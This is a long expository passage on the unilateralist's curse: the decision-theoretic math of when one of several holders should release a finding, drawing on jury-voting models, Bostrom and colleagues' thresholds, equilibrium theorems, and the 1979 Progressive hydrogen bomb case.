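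An invented example shows how this can happen. Three people must choose between options A and B, which are equally likely to be correct. Each privately runs a test that favours either A or B. If A is correct, the test favours A 90% of the time. If B is correct, it favours B only 60% of the time. A person whose test favours A should think, on that evidence alone, that A is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.4), or 69%, likely to be correct. A person whose test favours B should think B is 86% likely to be correct. Everyone therefore votes sincerely by following their own test.

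Now take a person whose test favours A and suppose that the other two vote sincerely. Her vote matters only if they disagree, in which case the three tests gave two results for A and one for B. The chance of getting these results, in a given order, is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 if A is correct, and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096 if B is. B is more likely, at 54%, because a result for B is rare when A is correct, so one such result outweighs two for A. She should therefore vote for B, since her vote matters only in this case.

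If everyone voted sincerely, this group would choose A when two of the three results favoured A, even though the combined evidence favours B. The person who votes against her own test is correcting a fault in how majority rule adds up the evidence, for the benefit of the whole group. Condorcet's theorem still holds for people who vote sincerely, but people who want the group to succeed may have reason not to vote that way.

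### A jury that must be unanimous

The effect is much stronger when a single person can decide the outcome. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) models the rule that a jury may convict only if every juror agrees. In the model, this rule can lead juries to convict many innocent defendants and acquit many guilty ones, although most people expect it to protect the innocent while freeing some of the guilty. A larger jury in the model may also convict more innocent people than a smaller one.

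In the model, the defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent before the trial. Each juror forms a private impression of the evidence. All the impressions are equally likely to be right, and whether one is right doesn't depend on whether the others are. The jurors all want to convict if the probability of guilt exceeds a certain level, their standard of reasonable doubt. They vote once, without discussion, and one vote to acquit frees the defendant.

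Suppose twelve jurors have impressions that are right 80% of the time, and each wants to be 90% sure before convicting. One of them has the impression that the defendant is innocent. If the others vote sincerely, her vote matters only when all eleven vote to convict, which means that eleven impressions point to guilt and only hers points to innocence. Each impression of guilt multiplies the odds of guilt by four, and hers divides them by four. The odds of guilt are therefore 4 to the power of 10, more than a million to one, so she should vote to convict.

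If every juror reasoned this way, they would all vote to convict whatever they had seen, and a vote to convict would no longer be evidence of anything. A juror with an impression of innocence should then go back to acquitting. The equilibrium lies in between. Jurors with an impression of guilt always vote to convict, and jurors with an impression of innocence do so with some probability s. A juror then votes to convict with a probability of 0.8 + 0.2s if the defendant is guilty and 0.2 + 0.8s if the defendant is innocent. A juror with an impression of innocence is willing to vote either way only if the eleven other votes, combined with her own impression, make her exactly 90% sure of guilt, or nine to one:

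((0.8 + 0.2s)/(0.2 + 0.8s))^11 × 1/4 = 9

The solution is s = 0.576, so jurors who privately think the defendant is innocent vote to convict more than half the time. The next table shows the same calculation for juries of different sizes.

| Number of jurors | Chance of voting to convict despite an impression of innocence | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|---|
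| 4 | 5.7% | 0.36% | 56.6% |
| 6 | 27.2% | 0.53% | 61.1% |
| 12 | 57.6% | 0.69% | 65.5% |
| 24 | 77.1% | 0.77% | 67.6% |

Adding jurors makes both errors more common here. Each new juror is another person who must agree to convict, but jurors respond by giving less weight to their own doubts, and for innocent defendants this second effect is larger.

Under the unanimity rule, twelve sincere jurors would convict an innocent defendant about four times in a billion, but they would acquit 93% of the guilty. The jurors count a false conviction as nine times as bad as a false acquittal, and even by that standard they do better in the equilibrium than by voting sincerely. They would do far better still if seven votes out of twelve were enough to convict. Sincere voting would then be an equilibrium for these jurors, and they would convict 0.39% of innocent defendants and acquit 1.9% of guilty ones.

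Real jurors talk before they vote, and a divided jury usually leads to a mistrial, after which the prosecution may retry the case. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds these two features to the model and finds general conditions under which sincere voting is an equilibrium. Under those conditions, unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule, so the case against unanimous juries is weaker than the first model suggests. The reasoning about a pivotal vote is still sound for people who must act without sharing what they know. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) reports a laboratory test in which many subjects voted to convict against their own evidence when the rule was unanimity.

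### Voters who are almost never pivotal

In a state or national election, the chance that one vote decides the result is minute. It may seem absurd to base a decision on a case that will almost certainly not occur. But the voter's choice makes no difference in the other cases, so they cannot favour one choice over another. The expected gain from voting for A instead of B is

P(pivotal) × E(gain from A instead of B | pivotal)

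A smaller probability of being pivotal makes the whole product smaller, but it cannot turn a gain into a loss. In the electorate of about 1,000 described above, the uninformed voter had reason to support B because a tie is thousands of times as likely when B is better, and that reason holds even though a tie is unlikely in either case. Feddersen and Pesendorfer accordingly find that a large change in population size dramatically changes the chance of being pivotal but leaves the pattern of voting and abstention in their model the same.

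This reply works only if voting is no burden at all. Feddersen and Pesendorfer concede that with even a slight burden, participation in a large election would disappear in their model, because the expected benefit of a vote is close to zero. Their explanation fits people who are already at the polls better than people deciding whether to go. Working out what a pivotal vote would imply also takes effort, and a voter with a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the election has little reason to do it.

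Acharya and Meirowitz (2017), in *Sincere voting in large elections*, give a further reason to doubt that the argument describes mass elections. They add to the model an unknown number of voters who have no evidence for either side and no preference between them. A close result in a large electorate may then mean that many people voted more or less at random, which tells a voter little about which candidate is better. In a 2014 draft with the same title, they show that in almost all environments of this kind, sincere voting is an equilibrium once the electorate is large enough. What a voter can learn from being pivotal therefore depends on how well she understands the other voters.

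Elections may also do more than pick a winner. If politicians adjust their policies to the number of votes each party gets, every vote has a small effect. *Voting as Communicating* points out that the usual reasoning about pivotal votes then no longer applies.

Holders of a finding differ from voters on most of these points. A holder's choice has an effect only in the decisive case, when all the others stay silent, and that case is not rare. In the earlier example of five naive holders with V = −1, the four others all stay silent 50% of the time. Even with twenty naive holders, each is decisive in about 4% of cases. A holder therefore has much more reason than a voter to work out what that case would imply, especially if a wrong release would do great harm.

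### Silence as a form of abstention

Bidders and voters make the same mistake when they act on evidence that is contradicted in the case where their choice decides the outcome. A naive bidder forgets that she wins when her rivals' estimates are lower than hers. In the same way, a naive voter forgets that her vote counts when informed people have voted the other way. The bidder can correct for this by offering less, but the voter can't make a similar adjustment and may do best to abstain and leave the decision to others.

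A holder can delegate the decision to release a finding by staying silent, just as a voter delegates by abstaining in the example of the status quo and the alternative. Suppose a finding has two holders. One knows V exactly and will release if it is positive. The other knows only that V is positive with a probability of 90%. If V is positive, the informed holder releases, and a second release adds nothing. If V is negative, the informed holder stays silent, and a release by the uninformed holder does harm. The uninformed holder can therefore only make things worse by releasing, even though releasing would very probably be the right choice if she were the only holder.

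Unlike abstaining in an election, however, staying silent favors one outcome. If every holder stays silent, the finding stays secret, whereas if every voter abstains, a coin toss picks the winner. The uninformed holder can safely defer only because she knows that somebody better informed is ready to release the finding. Without that guarantee, holders who all defer to one another could withhold something valuable. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's example similarly requires that at least one voter know the cost.

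Holders also can't offset partisans the way voters can. Uninformed independents can cancel the votes of A's supporters by voting for B. A holder can release the finding if a colleague is too reluctant to, but nobody can cancel a release by a colleague who is too eager.

In this respect release most resembles the unanimous jury. One holder can release without the others' agreement, just as one juror can acquit when a conviction needs every vote. If a juror considers the case where she alone would acquit, she sees that the other eleven have voted to convict, and she becomes less willing to acquit. Similarly, if a holder considers the case where she alone would release, everyone else has chosen silence, so she should require a higher estimate of the value of release before she acts.

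## The corrected rule for release

The argument for requiring a higher estimate has five steps. With some assumptions about the prior and the errors, it also determines how much higher the estimate should be.

### The argument in steps

1. A holder cares only about whether the finding comes out and what V is. She does not mind who releases it.
2. Her choice changes the outcome only if no other holder releases.
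3. She should therefore compare release with silence in that case alone.
4. In that case, every other holder's estimate fell below that holder's threshold.
5. If the holders' evidence is independent, all these low estimates are bad news about V.

She should therefore release only if the expected value of V, given her own estimate and the silence of all the others, is positive.

The third step is a matter of arithmetic. Let x be the holder's estimate and D the decisive case, in which nobody else releases. If she releases, the world gets V for certain. If she stays silent, the world gets V anyway unless D occurs, in which case it gets nothing. On average, releasing therefore gains

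P(D | x) × E(V | x, D)

As with a vote, the first factor cannot turn a gain into a loss, so whenever D is possible, the second factor determines whether she should release.

To apply the rule, she needs some idea of how many others there are and how they decide, but she doesn't need to know who they are, wait to see what they do, or believe that they are silent.

The fifth laboratory in the earlier example released because its own evidence gave V an expected value of +0.2. In the decisive case, it would also know only that its four naive colleagues had estimates below zero. The expected value of V, calculated numerically, would then be −0.70, so the laboratory should have kept quiet. Seeing all four estimates would have lowered this only to −0.80, because the laboratory could already infer most of what it needed to know from the fact that the others would not release.

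Each step depends on an assumption that can be false. A holder who wants credit for the discovery cares about more than V. A second release may not be entirely redundant. A silent colleague may never have considered the question, and holders who share a mistake will all stay silent because of it.

### A threshold that everyone can use

The fifth laboratory's colleagues were naive. If they had corrected for the curse, their silence would have been weaker evidence against release, because a cautious holder stays silent even when her estimate is mildly favourable. With four colleagues who release only when their estimates exceed 1.13, the expected value is −0.23, which is still negative but much closer to zero.

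Each holder's best threshold therefore depends on the others' thresholds. If there are two holders and the second naively releases above 0, the first should release only above 0.84. But if the first uses 0.84, her silence is weaker evidence against release than a naive holder's would be, so the second should use a threshold of only 0.41. The best reply to 0.41 is 0.61, the best reply to 0.61 is 0.51, and the sequence converges to 0.54, where each holder's threshold is the best reply to the other's.

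We can find the same number by looking for the threshold that would be best for the group if everyone used it. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal error is no greater than t. For a given V, all N holders stay silent with probability Φ(T − V)^N, so the expected value of a shared threshold T is

W(T) = E[V × (1 − Φ(T − V)^N)]

Now raise T by a tiny amount. This changes the outcome only if one holder's estimate lies in the narrow strip between the old threshold and the new one, and everyone else's lies below it. (The chance of finding two estimates in the strip is negligible.) The finding would have come out under the old threshold and stays secret under the new one, so the group loses V. The rate at which W changes is therefore

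W′(T) = −N × p(T) × E(V | my estimate is T, all others are below T)

where p(T) is the probability density of the event that a particular holder's estimate is exactly T and all the others are lower. Both N and p(T) are positive, so W stops rising only where the last factor is zero:

E(V | my estimate is T, all others are below T) = 0

This is also the condition for a holder at the threshold to be indifferent between release and silence, given that she is decisive. A careful holder would therefore choose for herself the threshold that is best for the group.

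Only one value of T satisfies the condition. With a higher T, the holder at the threshold has a more favourable estimate and the silent holders may have had more favourable ones too, so the expected value in the condition rises steadily with T and crosses zero once. Raising the threshold slightly prevents releases that are harmful on average if T is below the crossing point and beneficial on average if T is above it.

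Bostrom and colleagues derive their thresholds by maximising the group's expected value. In the same passage, they recommend reasoning from the decisive case, and the condition above shows why the two approaches agree. It also shows why they can treat "my estimate is the highest" and "nobody else would release" as one condition. When everyone uses the same T, the two events are identical for a holder whose estimate is exactly T.

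One formula in their 2013 version, however, doesn't match the surrounding advice. It gives the chance that a holder is the most optimistic one for each possible V, averaged over all her possible estimates. That average is 1/N whatever V is, because each of N interchangeable holders is equally likely to be the most optimistic, so updating on it would leave the prior unchanged. A holder learns something from being decisive only if she keeps her own estimate fixed while she considers what the others must have seen. The mistake doesn't affect their thresholds, which come from the separate calculation of the group's expected value.

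### Two holders, solved in full

With two holders, the condition has a short solution. Suppose the first holder's estimate is exactly T.

Given her own evidence, V follows a bell curve with mean T/2 and variance 1/2. The other holder's estimate is V plus an independent error with variance 1, so given the same evidence, it follows a bell curve with mean T/2 and variance 3/2.

The other holder stays silent if her estimate is below T. The distance from the mean to that cut-off, in standard deviations, is

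a = (T − T/2)/√(3/2) = T/√6

so the probability of silence is Φ(a). If we know that a normal variable with mean m and standard deviation s lies below a cut-off a standard deviations above its mean, its average falls to m − s × φ(a)/Φ(a), where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The average estimate of a silent colleague is therefore

T/2 − √(3/2) × φ(a)/Φ(a)

If the first holder knew both estimates, she would expect V to be their sum divided by 3, because the prior counts as a third piece of evidence with a value of 0. The expected value is then zero when her estimate and her colleague's average estimate add up to zero:

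T + T/2 − √(3/2) × φ(a)/Φ(a) = 0

Replacing T with a√6 and simplifying gives

aΦ(a)/φ(a) = 1/3

The solution is a = 0.221, and multiplying by √6 gives T = 0.54. We can check this for a first holder whose own estimate is +0.54. Before considering her colleague's silence, she would expect the colleague's estimate to be 0.27. Given the silence, she should expect it to be −0.54, which cancels her own.

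With more holders, the expected value is the sum of all the estimates divided by N + 1, so her silent colleagues' estimates must together cancel hers. The threshold has no formula as neat as the one for two holders, but a computer can find it quickly. Bostrom and colleagues report thresholds of 0.54 for two holders and 1 for four. The other figures in the table come from solving the same condition numerically.

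| Number of holders | Threshold for the estimate (T) | Expected value on her own evidence (T/2) | Chance that V is positive on her own evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 65% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 76% |
| 5 | 1.13 | 0.57 | 79% |
| 10 | 1.51 | 0.75 | 86% |

The last two columns show what a holder at the threshold believes before she thinks about the others. A holder who has already halved her estimate to allow for error should compare the result with the third column, because comparing it with the second would apply the correction twice and make her far too cautious.

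The last column may be the easiest to use, since people can often say how confident they are even when they can't put a number on V. A lone holder should release if she thinks release is more likely good than bad. A holder who is one of ten should be about 86% sure that release is good before she releases. So a holder who is 75% sure should release if she has one colleague and stay silent if she has nine, even though her evidence about the finding is the same.

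If five holders all use the threshold of 1.13, the chance that somebody releases a finding with V = −1 falls from 58% to 8%.

The threshold also depends on how accurate the estimates are. Let k be the share of her estimate that a holder keeps when she combines it with the prior, which was 1/2 above. The condition for two holders then becomes

aΦ(a)/φ(a) = (1 − k)/(1 + k)

If the errors have a variance of 3 while the prior still has a variance of 1, k is 1/4 and the threshold rises from 0.54 to 0.91. A holder at this threshold expects V to be only 0.23 on her own evidence, slightly less than the 0.27 she needed before. Most of the increase in the threshold is the ordinary correction for error, because she now trusts any estimate less. She would have to make that correction even if she were only comparing her own findings.

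### When the evidence is only yes or no

A threshold works because estimates come in degrees, so a cautious holder can insist on a higher one before releasing. Some evidence is cruder, such as a test that reads only favourable or unfavourable. Suppose each holder runs such a test, and it is right 75% of the time. Before any testing, release is as likely to be good as bad, and the benefit if it is good equals the harm if it is bad. Given whether release is good or bad, the holders' test results are independent.

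A lone holder with a favourable reading should release, since release is then 75% likely to be good. Now suppose three holders all follow the naive rule. One has a favourable reading and considers the case where the other two are silent, which means both have unfavourable readings. Her reading multiplies the odds that release is good by three, and each of theirs divides the odds by three, which leaves odds of one to three. Release is then only 25% likely to be good, so she should stay silent.

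The naive rule is therefore not an equilibrium here, just as Austen-Smith and Banks found that sincere voting need not be one. The more holders there are, the more strongly the silence of the others counts against a holder's own favourable reading. With fifteen naive holders, if one with a favourable reading is decisive, the other fourteen must have unfavourable readings, and the chance that release is good is less than one in a million.

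But staying silent isn't an equilibrium either. If all three holders reason this way, they stay silent whatever their tests show, and their silence gives no information about the readings. A decisive holder then has only her own favourable reading to go on, which makes release 75% likely to be good, so she should release. If everyone sees this and goes back to releasing on a favourable reading, silence becomes informative again and each holder again has reason to stay silent.

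The way out is to release only some of the time. Suppose each holder stays silent after an unfavourable reading and releases with probability r after a favourable one. If release is good, a holder gets a favourable reading 75% of the time, so she stays silent with probability 1 − 0.75r. If release is bad, she stays silent with probability 1 − 0.25r. A holder with a favourable reading is willing to do either only if the silence of her N − 1 colleagues exactly cancels her own evidence:

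3 × ((1 − 0.75r)/(1 − 0.25r))^(N−1) = 1

For three holders, the solution is r = 0.70. Each colleague's silence then divides the odds that release is good by about 1.73, and two silences together divide them by 3. With five holders r is 0.43, and with fifteen it is 0.15. The silences must together cancel one favourable reading, so each must count for less when there are more colleagues. A low r makes each silence nearly uninformative, because a colleague who seldom releases would probably have been silent anyway.

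Bostrom and colleagues describe a similar case in a note, with a green light that is right 75% of the time. They write that a group of several people does worse if everyone acts on every green light than if each person acts on a green light with some probability below one. With even prior odds and equal stakes, this is true only for three or more holders. The equation gives r = 1 for two holders, because one favourable and one unfavourable reading cancel out, and a holder with the favourable one has no reason to hold back.

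Unilateral release reverses the unanimous jury, because one holder is enough to cause a release, whereas one juror is enough to prevent a conviction. Like the jurors in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, holders override their own evidence more often as the group grows.

Holders need to randomise because the evidence is crude. If favourable readings differ in strength, holders can release on the stronger ones and stay silent on the weaker ones, which uses the evidence better and requires no randomising. In the model with normal errors, a holder is indifferent only when their estimate falls exactly on the threshold, which almost never happens.

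### Why the best shared rule is stable

A rule that is good for the group is of little use if each holder has reason to break it. Holders with a common aim have no such reason if they start from the best rule they can share. Armstrong (2012) proved this for the release problem in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, a short technical report that supplements the original paper.

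Armstrong assumes that the agents judge every outcome alike, are equally likely to see any given piece of evidence, and cannot communicate. Each agent has a finite set of possible observations, and a strategy assigns each observation a probability of going ahead. Since the agents are identical, they all end up with the same strategy. According to the theorem, if no other shared strategy is better, then everyone using this one is a *Nash equilibrium*, the kind of equilibrium that auction theorists look for. This also holds if the strategy is only better than the small changes that everyone could make to it together, or equally good.

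The proof depends on two facts. First, the probability that everyone stays silent is a product with one factor for each agent, so if one agent changes her strategy and the others don't, the expected value changes in proportion to the change in her strategy. Second, the agents are interchangeable, so the same small change has the same effect whoever makes it.

Suppose one of n agents could gain by switching to a different strategy. The gain is proportional to how far she moves toward that strategy, so even a small move would help. If all n agents made the same small enough move, the total gain would be close to n times the gain from one agent moving alone, because cases in which two agents act differently at once would be too rare to matter. The group would then have a better shared strategy close to the original one. This contradicts our assumption that no such strategy exists, so no agent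 could gain by switching.

A more general form of this idea goes back at least to McLennan's *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation* (1998), which studies voters who want the same outcome but have different information. In a game of common interest, a player who improves her own result improves everyone's, so nobody can gain by deviating from the best possible combination of strategies. The same is true of the best strategy that all the players can share. McLennan uses this to show that a jury theorem for sincere voters implies a version for strategic ones. The release problem is also a game of common interest, so although the naive rule is often not an equilibrium, there is always an equilibrium that does at least as well.

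Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, extend the result to any finite game in which all players get the same payoff, including games where only some of the players are interchangeable. Three university laboratories and two companies could therefore use one rule for the laboratories and another for the companies. Emmons and colleagues also prove that the theorem holds approximately if the players' payoffs differ slightly, so a holder with a small private stake in publication might gain by breaking the rule, but only slightly. They describe their result as apparently new, though Armstrong had proved the special case for release ten years earlier.

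By the theorem, the best shared rule is an equilibrium, but other equilibria may be very bad. Suppose every holder always releases, whatever her evidence. No holder is ever decisive, so none can improve matters by changing her own behaviour, and the group releases every harmful finding along with every good one. In a comparable example from Emmons and colleagues, two self-driving taxis must go to the same one of two places. If each tosses a coin, neither can do better by choosing differently on its own, yet the coin toss is the worst plan the two could share. Considering only the decisive case gives no guidance in a group that always releases, because that case never arises. The holders have to settle on a good rule for everyone, and the theorem then guarantees that none of them will have reason to leave it.

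A holder's incentive to keep to the shared rule depends on whether the rule involves chance. With normal errors and a threshold, a holder who moves her own threshold makes the expected outcome worse. With yes-or-no evidence and three holders, one who knows that the other two release 70% of the time after a favourable reading can release always, never or anything in between without changing the expected outcome. Armstrong proves that this is true of every shared optimum that involves chance, and calls such an equilibrium weak. A single holder has no incentive to keep to 70%, although the group does worse if everybody abandons it.

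### What different roles could achieve

Armstrong's theorem compares only strategies that all the holders share, and he thinks it plausible that they could do better with different roles. The example of three holders supports this. If a good release counts as +1, a bad one as −1 and silence as 0, three naive holders get an expected value of 0.203 per finding. If each releases 70% of the time after a favourable reading, the value rises to 0.227. If one always releases after a favourable reading and another never releases, it is 0.25, whatever the third does after a favourable reading. A single holder would also get 0.25, so with evidence this crude and no way to assign roles, the group does worse than any one of its members would alone.

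This weakness is typical of shared rules that involve chance. Emmons and colleagues prove that, outside certain special cases, two or more players can always improve on such a rule by making small changes in different directions. In the example, one holder could release slightly more often than 70% of the time and another slightly less. Either change alone gains nothing, but together they raise the expected value. When the best shared rule involves no chance, small changes cannot improve it. In games with random payoffs and two to five players, the best shared rule that Emmons and colleagues could compute involved chance in 36% to 60% of cases, depending on the size of the game.

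Bostrom and colleagues illustrate such an assignment of roles with a deliberately arbitrary norm that only the tallest person able to act may decide and everyone else abstains. This removes the bias towards release because only one person's estimate counts. They admit that nobody is likely to adopt the norm, and that it offers no protection if the tallest person is a poor judge. The holders must also know who the others are, or at least how tall they are. Holders who can't identify one another have to follow the same rule, because they have no way to tell who should take which role.

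### Whether only irrational holders face the curse

Some people have concluded from the corrected rule that the unilateralist's curse is a problem of irrationality. The forum post *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* argues that informal discussions say the curse affects altruistic people who act alone, but leave out that these people are irrational. It grants that the original result is correct and that Bostrom and colleagues are largely aware of this point. In one of its examples, each of fifteen holders has evidence that is right 75% of the time and should act on a favourable reading about 15% of the time.

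The post is right that a holder who understands her situation would not follow the naive rule in a group of three or more. But rational holders still make errors. In the example with three holders who each release 70% of the time after a favourable reading, at least one of them releases a bad finding 44% of the time, compared with 58% for three naive holders and 25% for a lone one. They also withhold 11% of good findings, while naive holders would withhold fewer than 2%. They use their evidence as well as they can under a shared rule, but most of the loss remains because they can't communicate and each has to guess what the others saw.

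"Irrational" is also a strong word for someone who weighs her evidence correctly but overlooks what her colleagues' silence would imply. To find the right threshold, she needs to know the prior, the accuracy of the estimates, the number of holders and the rule the others follow. Bostrom and colleagues add that real holders probably have different priors and overlapping evidence, and may not know how many others there are. Including all of this makes a model far more complex. They doubt that people can express the value of most real decisions as a single number, and conclude that the full calculation may usually be infeasible. The theorem about equilibrium doesn't help with the calculation, because it shows that a good shared rule is stable but not what the rule is.

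These are objections to computing T to two decimal places. A holder can still get much of the benefit from a rough version of the rule. She imagines learning that every other holder had looked at the finding and decided against release, and asks whether she would still think release was right. She doesn't need an exact count of the others. In the table, the confidence she needs rises by 15 percentage points between one holder and two, but by only 7 points between five holders and ten, so failing to notice that anyone else has the finding is a bigger mistake than misjudging how many others do.

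## What the silence of other holders shows

How far a holder should correct her judgment depends on why the others are silent. A holder who follows the rough rule imagines that everyone else looked at the finding and decided against release, but often they didn't. A colleague may stay silent because the law forbids her to speak, or because she never considered the question.

### How cautious the others are

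The two holders in this example have the same prior and errors as before. The table gives the first holder's best threshold for several kinds of colleague, calculated from the two-holder condition in the last section.

| How the colleague decides | Colleague's threshold | Best threshold for the first holder |
|---|---|---|
| Eagerly, unless release looks clearly harmful | −1 | 1.55 |
| By the naive rule | 0 | 0.84 |
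| By the best shared threshold | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Reluctantly | 1 | 0.35 |
| Very reluctantly | 2 | 0.10 |
| Never releases | none | 0 |

Suppose the first holder's estimate is 0.70, so on her own evidence she expects the value of release, V, to be 0.35. A naive colleague stays silent only if her estimate is below 0, and when she does, it averages −0.86. Her silence therefore lowers the expected value of release to −0.05, and the first holder should stay silent too. A careful colleague stays silent at any estimate up to 0.54, so her estimate when silent averages −0.51 and the expected value of release is still positive, at 0.06. If the colleague never releases, the first holder learns nothing from her silence and should decide as if she were alone.

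A holder can therefore correct too much by treating careful colleagues as naive. With two holders the mistake is small, but it grows quickly with the size of the group. A holder with four naive colleagues should release only above about 3.3, because four estimates below zero are strong evidence against release. If all five holders are careful but each believes the other four are naive, they will all use 3.3 when the best shared threshold is 1.13. The next table compares the calculated results, and its last column averages over all the findings that the prior allows.

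| Rule that all five holders use | Chance of release if V = −1 | Chance of release if V = +1 | Average value per finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive (T = 0) | 58% | over 99.9% | 0.21 |
| Best shared threshold (T = 1.13) | 8% | 95% | 0.33 |
| Correction for naive colleagues (T = 3.3) | under 0.1% | 5% | 0.07 |

The group that corrects too much does worse than the group that doesn't correct at all, because it withholds nearly all the mildly good findings and more than half of the findings with V = +2. It hardly ever releases anything harmful.

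If only one of the five makes this mistake, the group loses less than 0.01 per finding, because the other four still release most of what is worth releasing. The opposite mistake, in which a holder with four naive colleagues uses a threshold of 1.13 when she should use 3.3, lowers the average by only about 0.002, since her colleagues have usually released the finding anyway. A holder who can't tell whether the others are naive or careful can therefore use the best shared threshold fairly safely.

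### Holders who never made a decision

Suppose the colleague in the two-holder example has a 50% chance of being naive and a 50% chance of never having considered release. The first holder's best threshold then drops from 0.84 to 0.22. A colleague who never considered release is certain to be silent, while a naive one is silent only about half the time, so for a holder at the threshold, a silent colleague is 68% likely to be one who never considered it.

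The correction does not apply to holders who obey a legal ban whatever they think of the finding. The ban may itself be evidence if officials examined this finding before imposing it, but it then reflects only those officials' judgment and should not be counted again for each person it silences.

Holders who don't know what they have, such as a laboratory that has never analysed its own data, cannot have judged the finding, so their silence is no reason for caution. But they may limit what a release can achieve. If one of them is likely to notice the result and publish it next year, releasing it now only brings it out a year sooner.

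### The hydrogen bomb article

Several of these explanations apply to the article in *The Progressive* about a secret that four governments were keeping. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, a federal judge, Robert Warren, stopped the magazine in March 1979 from printing the article, which was written by the freelance writer Howard Morland. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which makes information about the design of atomic weapons "born secret", or classified from the moment it exists. People in the weapons programme were not free to publish even if they thought publication would do good, so the silence of those who knew most about the subject revealed little about their opinion of V.

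Morland said that all his information came from unclassified sources. If so, many readers of those sources had the pieces of the secret without realising it, and we can't infer anything from their silence. The four governments knew what they had, but a government with the hydrogen bomb has its own reasons to keep other countries from getting one. It would probably keep the secret even if release were good for the world.

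The others' silence therefore gave the editors little reason to raise their threshold, though their own estimate could still have been wrong. According to The Progressive, they accepted in court that press freedom has limits but denied that the article would do immediate, direct and irreparable harm. Judge Warren saw no plausible reason why the public needed the technical details. He also compared the two mistakes he could make, and thought that wrongly allowing publication might open the way to nuclear annihilation. That argument rests on the size of the possible harm, so it would have been just as strong if the magazine had been the only holder.

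The magazine was also not the first to publish. While the injunction was in force, physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources that gave the secret away. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it. Another newspaper then printed a letter from a private citizen, Charles Hansen, that disclosed the secret, and the government dropped its case. By the time Morland's article appeared in November, the magazine's decision to publish no longer determined whether the secret got out.

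### Different aims and different priors

The silence of a colleague who wants something other than the common good may be stronger or weaker evidence against release. If she would gain credit from publishing, she will release at lower estimates, like the eager colleague in the first table, so her silence is stronger evidence and the correction grows. If she would risk prosecution or her job, she behaves like a reluctant colleague and the correction shrinks. If her decision does not depend on V, no correction is needed.

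Another holder's silence can even be a reason to release. Suppose the colleague is an opponent who wants the harm that release would do, and who releases whenever she estimates that V is negative. Her silence means that V looked positive to her. By symmetry with the naive case, the first holder's best threshold is −0.84, so the first holder should release even if her own evidence is somewhat unfavourable. Armstrong's theorem doesn't apply to this pair, because it assumes that all holders judge every outcome alike.

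Differences in priors work in a similar way. Suppose the first holder is confident that the mean is 0. If her colleague's prior has a mean of −1, the colleague releases only above 1, and the first holder's best threshold is 0.35. If the colleague's prior has a mean of +1, the colleague releases above −1, and the first holder's best threshold is 1.55.

These replies assume that the first holder is right about the prior and her colleague is wrong. If the colleague is pessimistic because she has watched similar findings do damage, the first holder should move her own prior toward her colleague's. The economist Robert Aumann proved that rational people with the same prior cannot disagree once their final opinions are common knowledge. Bostrom and colleagues cite this result but consider the assumption of identical priors problematic. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* notes, however,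 that its argument against the naive rule largely holds even when priors differ, especially when each holder's evidence is accurate.

### People who chose not to become holders

Some people could have made the finding but stopped because they thought the work was dangerous. They can't release it, so they are not holders, and a holder who counts only the other holders will miss them. Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem when they discuss who should vote on release. A vote among those able to act may favour action, because some people who thought it a bad idea never acquired the ability.

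The same selection affects what a holder can infer from being alone. Suppose two researchers each estimate V early in a project, and one drops out because her estimate is negative. The other finishes and becomes the only holder. Her threshold should be 0.84, just as if both had finished, because her colleague dropped out for the same reason that a naive holder stays silent. If she only counted holders, she would use a threshold of 0 instead.

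People who drop out early may know less about the finding than those who complete it. If the errors in their estimates have a variance of 3 and the holder's have a variance of 1, the threshold is 0.47. It falls further if they may have left for lack of money or interest. But where researchers are known to avoid a line of work because of its dangers, counting only the remaining holders makes the correction too small. Agreement among those holders is weak evidence, because the people most likely to disagree have left the field.

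### When holders can wait and watch

So far, each holder has only supposed that the others are silent. If she can wait, she may observe their silence. When everyone already uses the best shared threshold, this observation gives her no reason to change her decision. If her estimate is above that threshold, release is worthwhile even if all the others are silent, so becoming more cautious after seeing their silence would count the same evidence twice.

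Waiting is more useful to a holder who doesn't know whether her colleagues are paying attention. She can learn little from a week of silence, but the longer they hold the finding without releasing it, the more likely it is that they decided against release, though they may just be waiting too.

Chamley and Gale (1994), in *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, studied this problem among investors. Only some investors have an opportunity to invest, and investing is likely to be more profitable when more of them have one. An investor with an opportunity can take it now or wait to see how many others invest, but nobody learns anything if everybody waits. According to Ohio State University's lecture notes on the model, investors in equilibrium typically invest now with the probability that makes the others indifferent between investing and waiting. The cost of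 delay then cancels the gain from watching. In a large market, a period of low investment ends in either a surge or a collapse, and investment can collapse even when returns are good.

The collapse in investment has a counterpart in release, but the surge does not, because the first release leaves the other holders with nothing to decide. Until then, a holder who watches sees only silence, so she never gets good news in time to use it. Holders also share the benefit if any one of them acts, so they have less reason than investors to let someone else go first.

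Two of the model's results still help in interpreting silence. When investors can reconsider at very short intervals, they herd and investment collapses quickly, but the possibility of herding disappears as the intervals get longer. And in a large enough group, extra investors only add to the number who delay. By analogy, silence should be stronger evidence against release when waiting does more harm. If a finding might help to stop an epidemic, a colleague who favoured release would probably have acted by now. But if waiting another month does no harm, the members of a large group may be silent simply because each is waiting to see what the others do.

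Silence can also spread from one holder to the next. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) analyses people who decide in turn, each after seeing what earlier people did. An *informational cascade* begins when the earlier actions outweigh someone's own evidence, so that she would act the same way whatever that evidence was. Her action then reveals nothing about her evidence, and everyone after her is in the same position. One example is a paper submitted to one journal after another, where each referee knows of the earlier rejections. Since a single acceptance ends the process, only rejection can cascade. A single release also ends the process, so among holders only silence can cascade.

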